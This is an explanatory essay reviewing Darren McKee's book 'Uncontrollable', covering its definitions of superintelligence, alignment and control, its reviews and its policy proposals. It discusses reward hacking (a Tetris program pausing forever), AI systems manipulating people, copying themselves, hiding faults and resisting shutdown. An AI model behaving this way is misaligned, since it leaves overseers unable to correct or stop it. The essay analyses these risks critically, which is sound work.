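# Darren McKee's "Uncontrollable": the book's case on superintelligence, its proposals and its reviews

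## The book and what it means by superintelligence

The Canadian policy adviser Darren McKee published *Uncontrollable: The Threat of Artificial Superintelligence and the Race to Save the World* in November 2023. The book introduces readers with no technical background to the worry that companies may soon build AI systems more capable than people, and that people may then be unable to correct or stop them. McKee calls such a system artificial superintelligence (ASI), though he sets a lower bar for the term than most writers do.

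McKee (2023) summarized the book's argument in *Announcing New Beginner-friendly Book on AI Safety and Risk*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers post. He argues that AI capabilities are rising rapidly and that we may not be able to fully align or control advanced systems, which creates risk. Nobody knows how large the risk is or when it will arrive, and McKee takes this uncertainty as a reason to be prudent and act now. This claim about what may happen is a good deal milder than the book's one-word title. Replying to a comment on the post, McKee said that he could have added a question mark. He chose the starker cover because the heads of leading AI companies believe their product could lead to extinction, and he described the text as "more nuanced and cautious".

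McKee came to the subject from policy work. According to the biography printed with his interview on the book site Writers N Authors, he has master's degrees in experimental psychology and public administration and more than 15 years' experience as a policy adviser. He spent part of his career as a foresight analyst, working through several plausible futures, without ranking them by probability, to test an organisation's assumptions. He advises AI Governance and Safety Canada, a network that works on AI policy, and hosts The Reality Check, a podcast on science and critical thinking. He has no degree in computer science, and the book draws together existing work. He named two earlier books on the same risk, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, among the sources he found most useful. His expertise is in institutions and decisions under uncertainty, so his own authority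 adds little to the book's technical claims, which depend on the research behind them.

McKee said in the announcement that he wrote the book because there were plenty of articles and podcasts on AI safety but no up-to-date book devoted to it for readers with no prior exposure. He warned people who already followed the field that they would find little new, and suggested they pass the book to friends, relatives and policymakers. He told the local news site Doppler, in *New beginner-friendly book on AI risk and safety*, that the public's understanding had fallen well behind what AI systems could do, and that he wanted citizens to have a say in the outcome. On page 15 of the book, in a passage he posted in *Darren McKee's Shortform*, he writes that small groups of people now largely decide how AI develops, and that readers who do not engage will have their future decided for them.

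The paperback of McKee's *Uncontrollable* came out on 17 November 2023 and runs to 354 pages. A Kindle edition followed a week later, and an audiobook read by McKee was out by 4 December. The Kindle listing names no publisher and McKee holds the copyright in the recording, which suggests that he published the book himself. According to a review in The Charlatan, the student newspaper of Carleton University in Ottawa, the book has three parts. The first covers intelligence and how AI works, the second covers the risk, and the third covers what societies and individuals can do. The opening chapter barely discusses AI. Each chapter ends with a short list of key messages, and McKee tested his examples on acquaintances who knew nothing about the field.

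### What counts as superintelligence

The book relies mainly on two terms, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI). AGI is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person. According to Zarathustra Goertzel's Goodreads review of *Uncontrollable*, McKee in effect equates AGI with human-level AI and puts ASI above it.

The book is less clear about how far above human level a superintelligence must be. Peter McCluskey quotes two of its definitions in his Bayesian Investor review, *Uncontrollable* (2025). An early one is "more intelligent than most of us". The main definition, which comes later, is a system that "can complete any intellectual task at an expert human level or above". McCluskey considers both weaker than usual. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread the term, reserves it for an intellect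 that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. Some hypothetical systems show where the three definitions differ.

| Imaginary system | "More intelligent than most of us" | Expert level at any intellectual task | Greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats a typical adult at nearly everything, but no specialist | Yes | No | No |
| Matches a good specialist in every field | Yes | Yes | No |
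| Proves theorems no mathematician can, but manages a simple project badly | Arguable | No | No |
| Outclasses the best specialists everywhere, as a chess engine outclasses a grandmaster | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The early definition is too loose to support an argument about catastrophe. Roughly half of humanity is more intelligent than most people, and McCluskey judged in January 2025 that existing AI models already understood Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics better than 90% of humans can. The expert-level definition is lenient about how capable a system must be but very strict about how broad its abilities must be. No human has ever met it, because nobody is at once an expert radiologist, tax lawyer and topologist. Read literally, it also excludes a system with one persistent weakness, however dangerous it is otherwise.

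McKee's bar for superintelligence is lower than Bostrom's, which makes it easier to reach soon but also makes the danger less obvious. Bayesian Investor notes that McKee is clearly thinking of something that might be powerful enough to destroy the world, and a system that merely equals a good human specialist does not obviously fit that description. Further arguments can probably close this gap. Software can run fast and its owners can copy it, so a system with expert ability in every field might amount to a very large staff of experts who never sleep and share what they know. It would also be an expert in AI research, which could carry it past the expert level. A reader can accept McKee's definition without accepting these further arguments.

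McKee defined the remaining two terms, alignment and control, in an interview with the mathematician and podcaster Spencer Greenberg, Clearer Thinking's *We can't mitigate AI risks we've never imagined* (2023). Alignment is whether an AI does what we want in the way we want, and control is whether we can stop it if it does not. Some researchers combine the two, and McKee said he separated them mainly to make them easier to explain. In the book, alignment takes up two chapters and control has its own.

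The separation also shows how the parts of his case depend on one another. We have little need to stop an aligned system, and a misaligned one does limited damage if we can stop it. McKee added that slower progress would make both problems less pressing, and that solving any one of these problems does much to relieve the others. The danger he describes therefore requires several things to go wrong together, so a critic who can show that even one of them will go right considerably weakens the whole argument.

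Greenberg pointed out a gap in this scheme. An AI might do exactly what its owner wants, and stop whenever its owner says so, while the owner uses it to dominate everyone else. McKee replied that he worries about this and mentions it in the book, though not in a chapter of its own, and that he counts the question of "whose values?" as part of the alignment problem. He compared it to four people ordering one pizza. Who counts as the "we" in his definitions is therefore a political question that engineering cannot settle.

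### Intelligence as power

McKee spends his first chapter on what intelligence has already done, because he thinks people underrate it. His favourite example is the cookie, which, as far as anyone knows, no other species has baked. Even a cookie requires people to grow and mill grain, refine sugar, build an oven and hold it at the right heat. Intelligence, as he put it to Greenberg, lets people rearrange matter, and the same ability produces cars and computers. If a modest advantage over other apes produced all this, an AI with an advantage over us might do things we would find equally hard to foresee.

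The cookie example is better than it looks, but it supports a slightly different conclusion, that baking a cookie takes both intelligence and a long accumulation of knowledge, tools and trade. No individual human could bake one from scratch, and people a hundred thousand years ago had brains much like ours but no ovens. Much of the accumulation came from slow trial and error in the physical world. An AI model that has absorbed a large share of what humans have written starts with much of that knowledge, but intelligence alone may not get it quickly through the stages where somebody has to build something and see whether it works.

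McKee's other main illustration compares you at 30 or 40 with you at four. The adult, he says, is a superintelligence compared with the child, who could not have imagined what the adult would be able to do. This conveys very well that the weaker party cannot list in advance the ways it might lose. McKee makes the same point with chess, where he knows he would lose to the best program but has no idea which moves would beat him.

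How much further does the comparison go? Not very far, I would expect most sceptics to answer, and they have some good reasons.

The childhood example overstates the step from AGI to ASI on McKee's main definition. That step is from a competent adult to an expert. Even if the system takes it in every field at once, it is much smaller than the gap between a four-year-old and an adult, who differ in almost every mental ability. The example instead illustrates Bostrom's kind of superintelligence, as does a comparison between humans and mice that another Goodreads reviewer found in the book.

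Intelligence is also only part of what gives adults power over small children. Adults are bigger, and they have money, legal authority and decades of experience. An AI would begin with none of these except, in a sense, the experience, and would have to acquire the rest from people or be given it. Nor would it face a lone child. It would face several billion adults with armies, courts and other AI systems. (One might reply that companies are already handing over access and authority, and this is in fact how McKee thinks control would slip away.)

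The childhood example also has no bearing on whether an AI would care about us, which is the question of alignment. If anything, it is reassuring, since most adults look after four-year-olds. Nor can a comparison between two humans show that there is as much room above adult ability as there is below it. Chess is better evidence of that, since programs now play far better than the best humans, but chess has fixed rules and both players can see the whole position. McKee wanted the childhood example to help readers imagine superintelligence, and it does that well, but it is weak evidence.

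When Greenberg asked what sets AI apart from earlier dangers, McKee named speed, insight and capability as ways it might exceed us. Speed is the simplest. A system that does an expert's work 50 times faster gets through a year of it in about a week, so institutions that need months to respond would be reacting to events long past. Even a system no cleverer than a human expert could have this advantage, so speed explains better than the other two why McKee's modest definition leads to such a large worry.

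McKee uses "insight" to mean seeing patterns in the world that people have missed. His example is the discovery that ordinary Wi-Fi signals can show where people are in a room and how they move. The signals had been passing through homes for years before anyone worked out this use for them. A system gains capability when it can turn such insights into action, and McKee worries that nobody can prepare a defence against a method they do not know exists. The Wi-Fi example shows that familiar things can have undiscovered uses. But people found this one, and it doesn't show how many comparable surprises remain or how quickly an AI could find them.

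### Systems that their makers do not fully understand

McKee devotes part of the book to explaining why engineers do not understand the AI systems they have built, though it is natural to assume they do. He told Greenberg that his account of image generators is the book's most technical passage. He thought readers needed an explanation of why nobody understands these systems, rather than just the claim.

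The reason is how developers make them. An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image generators, is a very long series of simple calculations. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes on the total in slightly altered form. At first the weights are arbitrary and the output is nonsense. A training program then compares the output with a target, which for a language model is usually the next piece of a real text. It calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the error, and shifts it slightly that way. After a vast number of repetitions, the network is good at the task. Developers choose the data, the target and the procedure, but the training process sets the weights, which hold what the model has learned. A large model has billions of them.

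This is what McKee means when he says in the Writers N Authors interview that AI systems do most of the learning on their own, so no one can say precisely why ChatGPT gives the answer it does. His wording is a little loose, since people steer the process heavily and usually train the model further on human judgements of its answers. But his conclusion holds, because developers can inspect every number in the network and follow every step of the arithmetic and still be unable to explain why the model gave a particular answer. Researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability are trying to find such explanations, and McKee supports their work because it would help with present-day harms as well as future ones. The point has since become standard. Greenberg discussed it with Nate Soares, another writer on AI risk, in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025),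 where the shorthand was that AI systems are "grown" rather than "crafted".

This kind of ignorance is not always dangerous. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. They could rely on it because they had seen it work in many patients and the drug stayed the same from year to year. AI developers can also observe how a model behaves, but they replace it with a more capable one every few months, and the old model's good behaviour is only partial evidence of how the new one will behave. Opacity does not show that a system is misaligned, but it removes the most direct way of checking, so developers have to rely on behavioural tests.

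McKee also sets aside philosophical questions that don't affect how an AI behaves. He told Greenberg that he spends about a paragraph of the book on whether an AI could be conscious and a couple on whether it could "really" have goals. He finds both questions interesting, and thinks the possible suffering of digital minds might deserve a book of its own, but he doesn't need to answer either question for his purposes. A virus can kill millions of people without being conscious, and he considers it "good enough" that systems act as if they have goals.

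McKee seems right to set consciousness aside, since the harm a system does depends on what it does, whether or not it experiences anything. Goals are harder to set aside. A virus does the same thing everywhere and doesn't make a new plan when someone blocks it. Greenberg worried that a clever agent, unlike the internet or a virus, might work around attempts to stop it, and McKee agreed that this was the more alarming case. To do that, a system has to pursue the same end consistently, even when circumstances change and people get in its way. McKee can leave open whether such persistence amounts to "really" having a goal, but his argument about control depends on advanced systems being persistent in this way.

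## How the book argues that AI could escape human control

McKee's case has four premises:

1. AI capabilities are rising so fast that a superintelligent system may arrive before anyone knows how to make it safe.
2. Its makers may fail to align it, so that it does something other than what people want.
3. People may then be unable to stop it.
4. A superintelligent system that is misaligned and out of control would do catastrophic harm, possibly killing everyone.

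McKee set out the first three when he announced the book. Peter McCluskey's review on Bayesian Investor suggests that the book explains the fourth much less fully.

### Several failures at once

McKee told Spencer Greenberg on Clearer Thinking that the concern about advanced AI involves several things that "must necessarily happen together to some extent". He said the book doesn't use conditional probability, at least by name. A little of it makes this structure easier to see, though. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration and are not McKee's.

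Suppose there is a 50% chance that progress outruns safety work, a 40% chance that alignment fails and a 30% chance that control fails. If these are independent and a disaster requires all three, its probability is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6%. Halving any one of the three probabilities halves the chance of disaster, and solving any one problem completely reduces it to zero. This is the hopeful side of McKee's argument, because preventing a disaster doesn't require solving every problem.

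The failures are not independent, though. Fast progress leaves less time to test whether a system is aligned and to build ways of stopping it. A misaligned system is also harder to stop, because it may hide its faults or resist correction. Suppose progress has a 50% chance of being fast, alignment fails 60% of the time when progress is fast and 20% of the time when it is slow, and control fails 60% of the time when progress is fast and alignment has failed. The chance of all three happening is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 18%. Alignment fails 40% of the time overall, and control can still fail 30% of the time overall if it fails less often in the other cases. Multiplying the overall rates would give 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6%, which is a third of the actual chance in this example.

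Multiplying also overstates how much slow progress helps, because it treats slow progress as a complete safeguard. A misaligned system that nobody could stop would be dangerous even if it took fifty years to arrive. Speed mainly makes the other two failures more likely. Suppose control fails for 20% of misaligned systems when progress is slow. The chance that alignment and control both fail is then 4% with slow progress (0.2 × 0.2) and 36% with fast progress (0.6 × 0.6). Fast progress triples the chance of each failure, which makes the combination nine times as likely.

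Part of the worry about speed is that new abilities can come as a surprise. Greenberg pointed out that developers trained models to imitate internet text and then found that the models could solve simple maths problems and write some code, which nobody had thought to measure in earlier models. McKee added that models trained mainly on English turned out to speak many languages. He called leaps that are hard to anticipate "a primary concern". Greenberg worried that safety tests that worked on one generation of models might fail on the next.

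### Why a rule is not enough

McKee introduces alignment through Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, science-fiction rules from the 1940s. They require a robot not to harm a human or allow one to come to harm through inaction, to obey human orders unless that would break the First Law, and to protect itself unless that would break either of the others. McKee devotes a chapter to the laws to show that simple rules do not work. According to Bayesian Investor, he calls them "not even remotely viable". He asks, for instance, whether an AI could perform cancer surgery, since cutting into the patient is itself an injury.

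McCluskey thinks this concern is out of date. He used to worry that developers would have to program something like the laws into AI systems before the systems were clever enough to understand them. By January 2025 he could point to models that understood the laws better than most people do, while developers could still at least partly change the models' goals. Such a model has enough common sense to handle the surgery question. He considers the laws flawed, but close enough to workable that people will be tempted to use them.

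The First Law's ban on harm through inaction frightens him. An AI that took it seriously would move most of the world's resources from things like beer and skiing to curing cancer and depression. It would also put off obeying anyone until it had prevented all the harm it could, which might take a very long time. When McCluskey asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, about the law in the abstract, its answers suggested that future AIs would treat the law much as an average person would. After he pressed it on projects such as curing cancer, Claude answered that well over 90% of developed countries' GDP would probably go to reducing harm. McCluskey wondered whether it was just telling him what he wanted to hear.

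This informal test seems to support McKee's argument somewhat. Claude could produce two very different readings of the First Law, depending on how the user steered the conversation. Anyone relying on the law would want to know which reading a system would apply when running a hospital's budget.

A system may understand a rule and still fail to follow it. McKee described to Greenberg a program that had to play Tetris without losing, so it paused the game indefinitely. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means meeting the measure of success without achieving the purpose behind it. McKee compared such machines to lawyers looking for loopholes. To show how the book explains technical ideas, he also gave the example of a host who runs out of time before a party and stuffs the remaining clutter into a closet so the home looks clean.

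McCluskey's point about understanding is a good answer to the Tetris problem, because the program lacked any understanding of what the game was for, and better understanding might have fixed the problem. His point does little to address the example of the host, who already knows what a clean home is. The host hides the mess because guests judge by what they can see, and a cleverer host would hide it better.

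McCluskey has lingering doubts about how thoroughly developers can turn a system that began by predicting the next piece of text into one that obeys three laws. Telling a current model to obey them creates conflicts with the other pressures on its goals, and he is unsure whether companies will care enough to resolve those conflicts fully. McKee does not discuss this question, which McCluskey thinks may be because it would require more technical detail than McKee wanted.

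### Accident, misuse and power-seeking

The book's other alignment chapter says AI systems may cause harm by accident, through misuse by bad actors or by seeking power for themselves. McKee told Writers N Authors that power-seeking becomes possible if systems are highly autonomous and capable. He gave Greenberg the examples of an AI that manipulates people, makes money for itself or copies itself. He cited AI systems that win at poker, and others that have behaved manipulatively in simulated settings, as early signs of such abilities. The manipulative behavior is more relevant. Winning at poker is weak evidence, because a program can bluff very well in a game without pursuing anything outside it.

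Misuse does not fit the combined-failure argument well. An AI that helps a terrorist design a weapon is aligned with its user and under the user's control, as is the AI in Greenberg's example of an owner who uses it to dominate everyone else. McKee also warns that people can easily make a model less safe, or manipulate it into giving answers its developer meant it to refuse, so misuse may need fewer things to go wrong than other routes to harm. McCluskey would change Asimov's laws to rank obedience above avoiding harm, which would make an AI easier to correct but also easier to misuse.

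These problems lead back to the question of whose values count. In McKee's example, four friends ordering a pizza disagree about the toppings and even the restaurant. He adds that one person's values also change between childhood and adulthood. Some disputes are easy to settle, since the friends can order two pizzas and people with different tastes can use AI systems with different settings. Disputes are harder to settle when everyone has to live with the same decision, such as how an army uses AI or how much risk a company may impose on the public. McKee told Greenberg that nobody elected Sam Altman of OpenAI or Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to make such decisions. He sees no obvious way to solve moral philosophy in the next couple of years. He hopes people can muddle through by talking more in democratic settings, but he isn't confident that they will.

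### The missing step to extinction

McCluskey writes that McKee "doesn't quite explain how misalignment implies extinction". McCluskey says that if he relied on the book alone, he would see a large risk of a future like the one in *WALL-E*, a 2008 film in which machines keep people safe, idle and overfed aboard a spaceship. He would be confused about why McKee and many experts were talking about extinction. The Charlatan reports that a chapter called "Artificial Superintelligence Is A Risk To Humanity" gives a 10% chance of extinction from advanced AI if people ignore experts' risk assessments. That estimate doesn't explain how extinction would happen.

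McKee's use of Asimov probably contributes to the gap. An AI that takes the First Law too far might take away people's freedom, but it would go to great lengths to keep them alive. Extinction requires a system that gives little or no weight to human survival, which is a different kind of misalignment.

Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for this step in *Superintelligence*. A system can usually pursue its goals better, whatever they are, with more computing power, energy and materials, and without people who might switch it off. If it does not care about human welfare, it has no reason to leave people the resources they live on, and some reason to remove them as a threat. Critics can dispute each part of this. A system might have modest goals that require few resources. Even a slight concern for people might be enough to save them, since a superintelligence would need to give up little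 to spare them. And an AI with a reason to remove humanity might still fail to do so.

Lawfare, a site on law and national security, reviewed a much starker book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and grouped McKee's book with it. According to the reviewer, the risk of extinction depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The reviewer found that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle these questions, and perhaps cannot. A fuller explanation from McKee would have helped readers follow the argument, but might not have made them more certain.

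McCluskey mostly forgives the omission because he thinks few upcoming decisions depend on whether AIs would treat us like pets or the way humans treated Neanderthals. That seems right for modest measures such as safety testing, which would be worthwhile in either case, but it is less convincing for drastic ones. A government considering whether to halt AI development for years, and give up the medical advances it might bring, would have good reason to ask which of the two futures it was preventing.

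### How people might give up control

McKee thinks people are likely to lose control of AI partly because they won't want to keep that control. They will like what AI does for them, as many already enjoy image generators, and companies will make a lot of money by building it into office software and personal assistants. Armies and governments also have uses for it. Most individual decisions to adopt AI are reasonable, so nobody has to make a serious mistake at this stage.

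The next step is dependence, which McKee explained to Greenberg using the example of a phone. You choose your phone and decide when to use it, but your control is limited because you would lose a lot by giving it up, and you can't really have one without accepting user agreements or connecting it to the internet. He expects the same to happen with AI as society reorganises around it.

The phone is a good example of dependence, but as McCluskey notes, consumers have given up control to the companies that make phones, so people still have it. For humanity as a whole to lose control of AI, the companies and governments in charge would have to lose it too. One pressure in that direction, McCluskey writes, is that a military that keeps people involved in its decisions will react too slowly to compete with a more automated one. He also points out that some people will accept large risks for the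 benefits, since even a 1% chance of centuries of extra life may be worth a lot to someone who expects to die in a few years. He finds McKee's analysis here not quite conclusive, but more than enough to create a presumption of danger.

McKee says that the book discusses switching an AI off under the heading "Can't we just shut it off?", along with keeping it "in a box", cut off from the outside world. In answering Greenberg, he compared shutting down an advanced AI to shutting down the internet. Hospitals, city services and global commerce depend on the internet, and engineers built it to keep working when parts of it fail. It has no kill switch. To use one, countries and businesses would have to agree in advance on when to shut the internet down, and then act quickly. A kill switch would also be an ideal target for terrorists, which gives everyone a reason not to build one. An advanced AI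 model could similarly run on many servers in many countries, each with its own laws, and some copies might be on the dark web.

The comparison works better for AI in general than for any particular system. Governments have shut down the internet within their own borders, as Egypt's did for several days in 2011, but nobody can shut it down everywhere at once. A company that runs a faulty model on its own servers can withdraw it and go back to the previous version without shutting down AI as a whole. The company would lose money and annoy customers, but withdrawing a model is far easier than shutting down the internet. The company loses that option if it has published the model's weights or someone has stolen them, since others may then have copies. Going back also helps little if the older versions have the same fault.

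Greenberg's worry about clever agents is a different problem for the analogy, since the internet does not try to stop anyone from shutting it down. McKee replied that his analogies are only "mental stepping stones" and that AI is not quite like the internet or nuclear weapons. He thinks people should be more concerned where the comparison fails.

That reply is fair up to a point, but it combines two different arguments. One is that people could become unwilling to switch AI off, as the internet example shows, and plenty of experience with other technologies supports this. The other is that an AI would itself resist, and the internet is weak evidence for that. The usual reason for expecting resistance is that a system cannot finish its task once it is switched off. Stuart Russell, whose *Human Compatible* was one of McKee's sources, illustrates this with a robot that cannot fetch coffee if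 it is dead. The robot could resist without fearing death or having a survival instinct, but it would have to understand that it can be switched off, care more about finishing the task than about obeying, and have some means of preventing the shutdown. Developers can work on each of these conditions.

### The Future of Life Institute interview

McKee had also discussed self-preservation a few days earlier with Gus Docker in *Darren McKee on Uncontrollable Superintelligence*, a podcast episode released on 1 December 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. In the forum post *giving away copies of uncontrollable by darren mckee*, a reader recommended the episode because it covers "a decent amount of the material".

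The conversation lasted more than an hour and a half. It covered uncontrollable superintelligence first, then AI goals and the "virus analogy", which McKee also used with Greenberg, and then spent about eleven minutes on the speed of AI thinking. Speed matters a good deal for the off-switch, because a much faster system could respond while officials were still deciding whether to shut it down.

A narrow AI system does one kind of task, while an autonomous one acts without a person approving each step. Breadth and autonomy don't always go together. A self-driving car is narrow and largely autonomous, while a chatbot that only answers questions has broad abilities but leaves people to act. The loss of control that McKee describes is most plausible for a system that is both broad and autonomous, because it can search many fields for a way around an obstacle and then take it.

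An unreliable AI system causes more accidents, but would also be bad at carrying out a long plan against its owners. If it gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it completes a 50-step plan only about 8% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 95% of the time. So the improvements in reliability that customers want for everyday work would also make a misaligned system much harder to stop.

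The episode spent about two and a half minutes on whether alignment has a unified solution. McKee's three routes to harm suggest that no single solution would be enough. A method that made AI systems reliably do what their users intend would prevent many accidents and probably much power-seeking, but it would not stop a user who intends harm.

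## Why the book says to act now, and what it proposes

McKee separates the question of when ASI might arrive from the question of how dangerous it would be, and gives each its own chapter. People often conflate the two. He told Clearer Thinking that separating them helps show what people disagree about, since someone may expect very capable AI within five years and still think it will do no harm.

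Some invented numbers show why the distinction matters. Suppose Ana gives ASI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Ben gives it a 10% chance of arriving by then and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Both put the overall risk at 5%. If a breakthrough made ASI certain to arrive by 2035, Ana's estimate of the risk would rise to 10% and Ben's to 50%.

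### The dates and the 10% figure

McKee predicts ASI in 10 years at the start of the book, according to Peter McCluskey's review on Bayesian Investor. Later, after giving his expert-level definition, he says it might take 10 years or 30, which means 2033 to 2053 counting from publication. McCluskey thinks this wavering reflects expert opinion fairly well.

McKee told Greenberg that "everyone is kind of guessing" about advanced AI, though some guesses are better than others. He bases his dates on expert surveys, the views of leading researchers and the forecasting site Metaculus, where the forecast at the time was AGI by 2030 or sooner. He also cites the history of flight. In 1903, about two months before the Wright brothers flew, the *New York Times* predicted that flight was one to ten million years away, and in 1901 one of the brothers had guessed 50 years. The example shows that even insiders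 can be badly wrong, but McKee chose one where progress came sooner than predicted. Forecasts can also be too early, as when the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

Some forecasts from late 2026 put ASI much earlier than McKee does. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35–65% chance in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That level of ability is close to McKee's definition of ASI, and 2028 is about five years before his earliest date. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are more sceptical in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They also expect capabilities to improve quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They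 see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If that gap lasts, it would postpone ASI as McKee defines it.

McKee probably took the 10% chance of extinction from experts and adopted it as a working number. The Charlatan ties it to experts' risk assessments. Zarathustra Goertzel's Goodreads review describes an analogy in which McKee asks whether you would use a phone with a 10% chance of blowing your head off. Goertzel takes him to mean that the risk may be above 10% and that we should act as if it is. McKee was less precise with Greenberg, and talked about how people should prepare if they thought the chance of great harm was one to five percent, or maybe 10.

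One possible source is a 2022 survey led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, since McKee named her surveys among his indicators. Of 738 respondents, 48% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some respondents also estimated the chance that a failure to control AI would lead to extinction or something similarly severe, and their median answer was 10%. Others estimated the chance of the same outcome from AI by any route, and their median was 5%, although this chance cannot be lower because it includes failures of control. The answers evidently depend a good deal on the wording, or on who got which question.

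Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the group's next survey because many of its questions came from an existential-risk perspective. Half of those who did answer put the risk at 5% or more. These surveys are decent evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, but poor evidence for any particular number. Well-known individuals often give higher estimates than the book does. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20% for extinction and Elon Musk at up to 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction.

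### Why McKee thinks nobody can stay neutral

McKee argues that uncertainty about these numbers doesn't excuse inaction. Some people think AI will cause no serious problem and governments can leave it alone. Others expect something dangerous within two to five years. Someone who can't decide between them and so does nothing has in practice supported the first group's policy. McKee told Greenberg that he was not 100% confident in this argument. Greenberg replied that people have limited attention and must accept the default on most issues, which McKee granted. Goertzel found the book polarising in its insistence that uncertainty doesn't excuse inaction.

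McKee is right that inaction has consequences, but that doesn't show that AI deserves attention ahead of other issues people ignore, such as asteroids or antibiotic resistance, because inaction has consequences there too. He argues more convincingly that societies usually take years or decades to organise against a problem, so if preparing takes 10 or 20 years, they need to start now even if ASI is 20 years away. As an example, he said the world was no better prepared for a pandemic after COVID-19 than before. Greenberg doubted that McKee believed this, and McKee conceded that the picture was mixed.

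Institutions can also move fast once a danger is visible. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone in 1987, two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. McKee's worry makes most sense if there is no equally clear warning about AI, or if it comes too late. But Kapoor and his co-authors point out that slow institutions are also slow to adopt AI, which leaves more time to deal with the harms that come from widespread use. Slow adoption would not help much against a system that escaped from the company training it.

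Greenberg pointed out that people draw opposite conclusions from not knowing what will happen. Some want precautions, while others say that anyone demanding massive measures must be overconfident. McKee answered by asking whether people would rather be overprepared or underprepared. That is easy to answer for modest measures. For drastic ones, the question assumes that the measure at least reduces the danger.

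Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10%, and a long halt to AI development would either cut it to 5% or raise it to 20% by moving the work to less careful countries. A government that is 80% sure the halt would help should expect a risk of 8% (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20%). If it is only 60% sure, it should expect 11%, which is worse than no halt. These invented figures show how uncertainty can count against a drastic measure even when the stakes are enormous. A milder measure, such as an audit, seems less likely to double the risk.

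Uncertainty is therefore a reason for governments to favour steps they can reverse and learn from, though these need not be small. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that if transformative AI is possible at all, the case for "radical efforts to preserve optionality" is overwhelming.

### What McKee wants governments to do

The book calls for a "moonshot" to develop safe, advanced AI within the decade, which would mean by about 2030. McKee's other proposals appear below in the order they would affect a new AI model.

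Work on safety has to begin well before a model is developed. McKee wants governments to invest heavily in safety research, and told Writers N Authors that people building AI outnumber safety researchers 100 to 1. Governments have a good reason to pay, since a company that publishes a safety method bears the whole cost while its competitors share the benefit.

Under compute governance, authorities would know who holds enough advanced chips to train a frontier model, and how they use them. This is practical because such training takes thousands of specialised chips, which are much easier to count than programmers or ideas. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer chips. If the number needed halved every year, a rule that covered clusters of 10,000 chips would have to cover clusters of 1,250 three years later to include equally capable systems.

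Licensing would let the government refuse permission. Goertzel says the book suggests certificates for running models on powerful hardware. McKee wants regulation to apply mainly to multi-billion-dollar firms, although transparency rules could apply to all AI companies. He also wants those firms to improve their online and physical security, because a licence doesn't restrain someone who steals the model.

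McKee told Greenberg that companies should have to pass safety checks before they train a model, as well as before they release it. A dangerous model could leak or do harm inside the company before its release. But a check before training can't test the model itself, so it has to rely on the previous model and the developer's plans and predictions.

McKee would therefore make companies predict in writing what a model will be able to do, much as scientists preregister a trial. A company might say that its next model will have five times the computing power and list the abilities it expects as a result. If the predictions are mostly right, regulators can trust the company a little more. If they are completely wrong, the company does not understand what it is building, and McKee would give it less leeway.

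Regulators would need a way to score these predictions. One standard method, which McKee does not mention, squares the gap between each stated probability and the result, then averages the squares, so lower scores are better. A company that makes ten predictions at 90% confidence and gets nine right scores 0.09. With only five right it scores 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by saying 50% every time. Scores would penalize false confidence, but they would not cover abilities the company had not thought to list. Regulators could partly fix this by also counting the important abilities the company failed to predict.

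Before release, evaluators would test what the finished model can do, and auditors would check that the company had followed its own procedures. AI-generated pictures and text would be labelled. If the model still caused harm, liability rules would make the company pay, which gives it a reason to look for faults earlier. Liability works best for harms that a company can survive and a court can assess. No company could compensate anyone for extinction, so the threat of a lawsuit adds little to the reason its staff already have to prevent it, which is that they would die too.

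### Is this a moonshot?

McCluskey thinks these policies fall well short of one. He compares them to the work of the Department of Homeland Security or today's NASA, and says they would make people "think 10% more carefully" before mostly carrying on. He is least impressed by labels, because a misaligned ASI or a professional disinformation agency would ignore the law. He considers liability one of the safer ideas, but warns that if it slowed American companies a lot, the most powerful AI might come from countries with weaker legal systems. He thinks public research funding is the proposal most connected with making ASI safe.

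The criticism of labels is correct about superintelligence, but McKee has another reason to include them. He told Greenberg that people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction should each list 5 to 15 policies and work together on the ones that overlap. Labels might bring in allies who would also support audits, but they might equally let politicians say they had dealt with AI.

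McCluskey also objects that Apollo relied on rocket scientists who had proved their expertise. Many people think they know how to fix something like Asimov's laws, but they don't agree on which fixes are promising, and McKee has no plan for deciding whom to trust. McCluskey suspects that researchers have already found a few strategies that would work, but that their arguments are too weak to persuade most of their colleagues.

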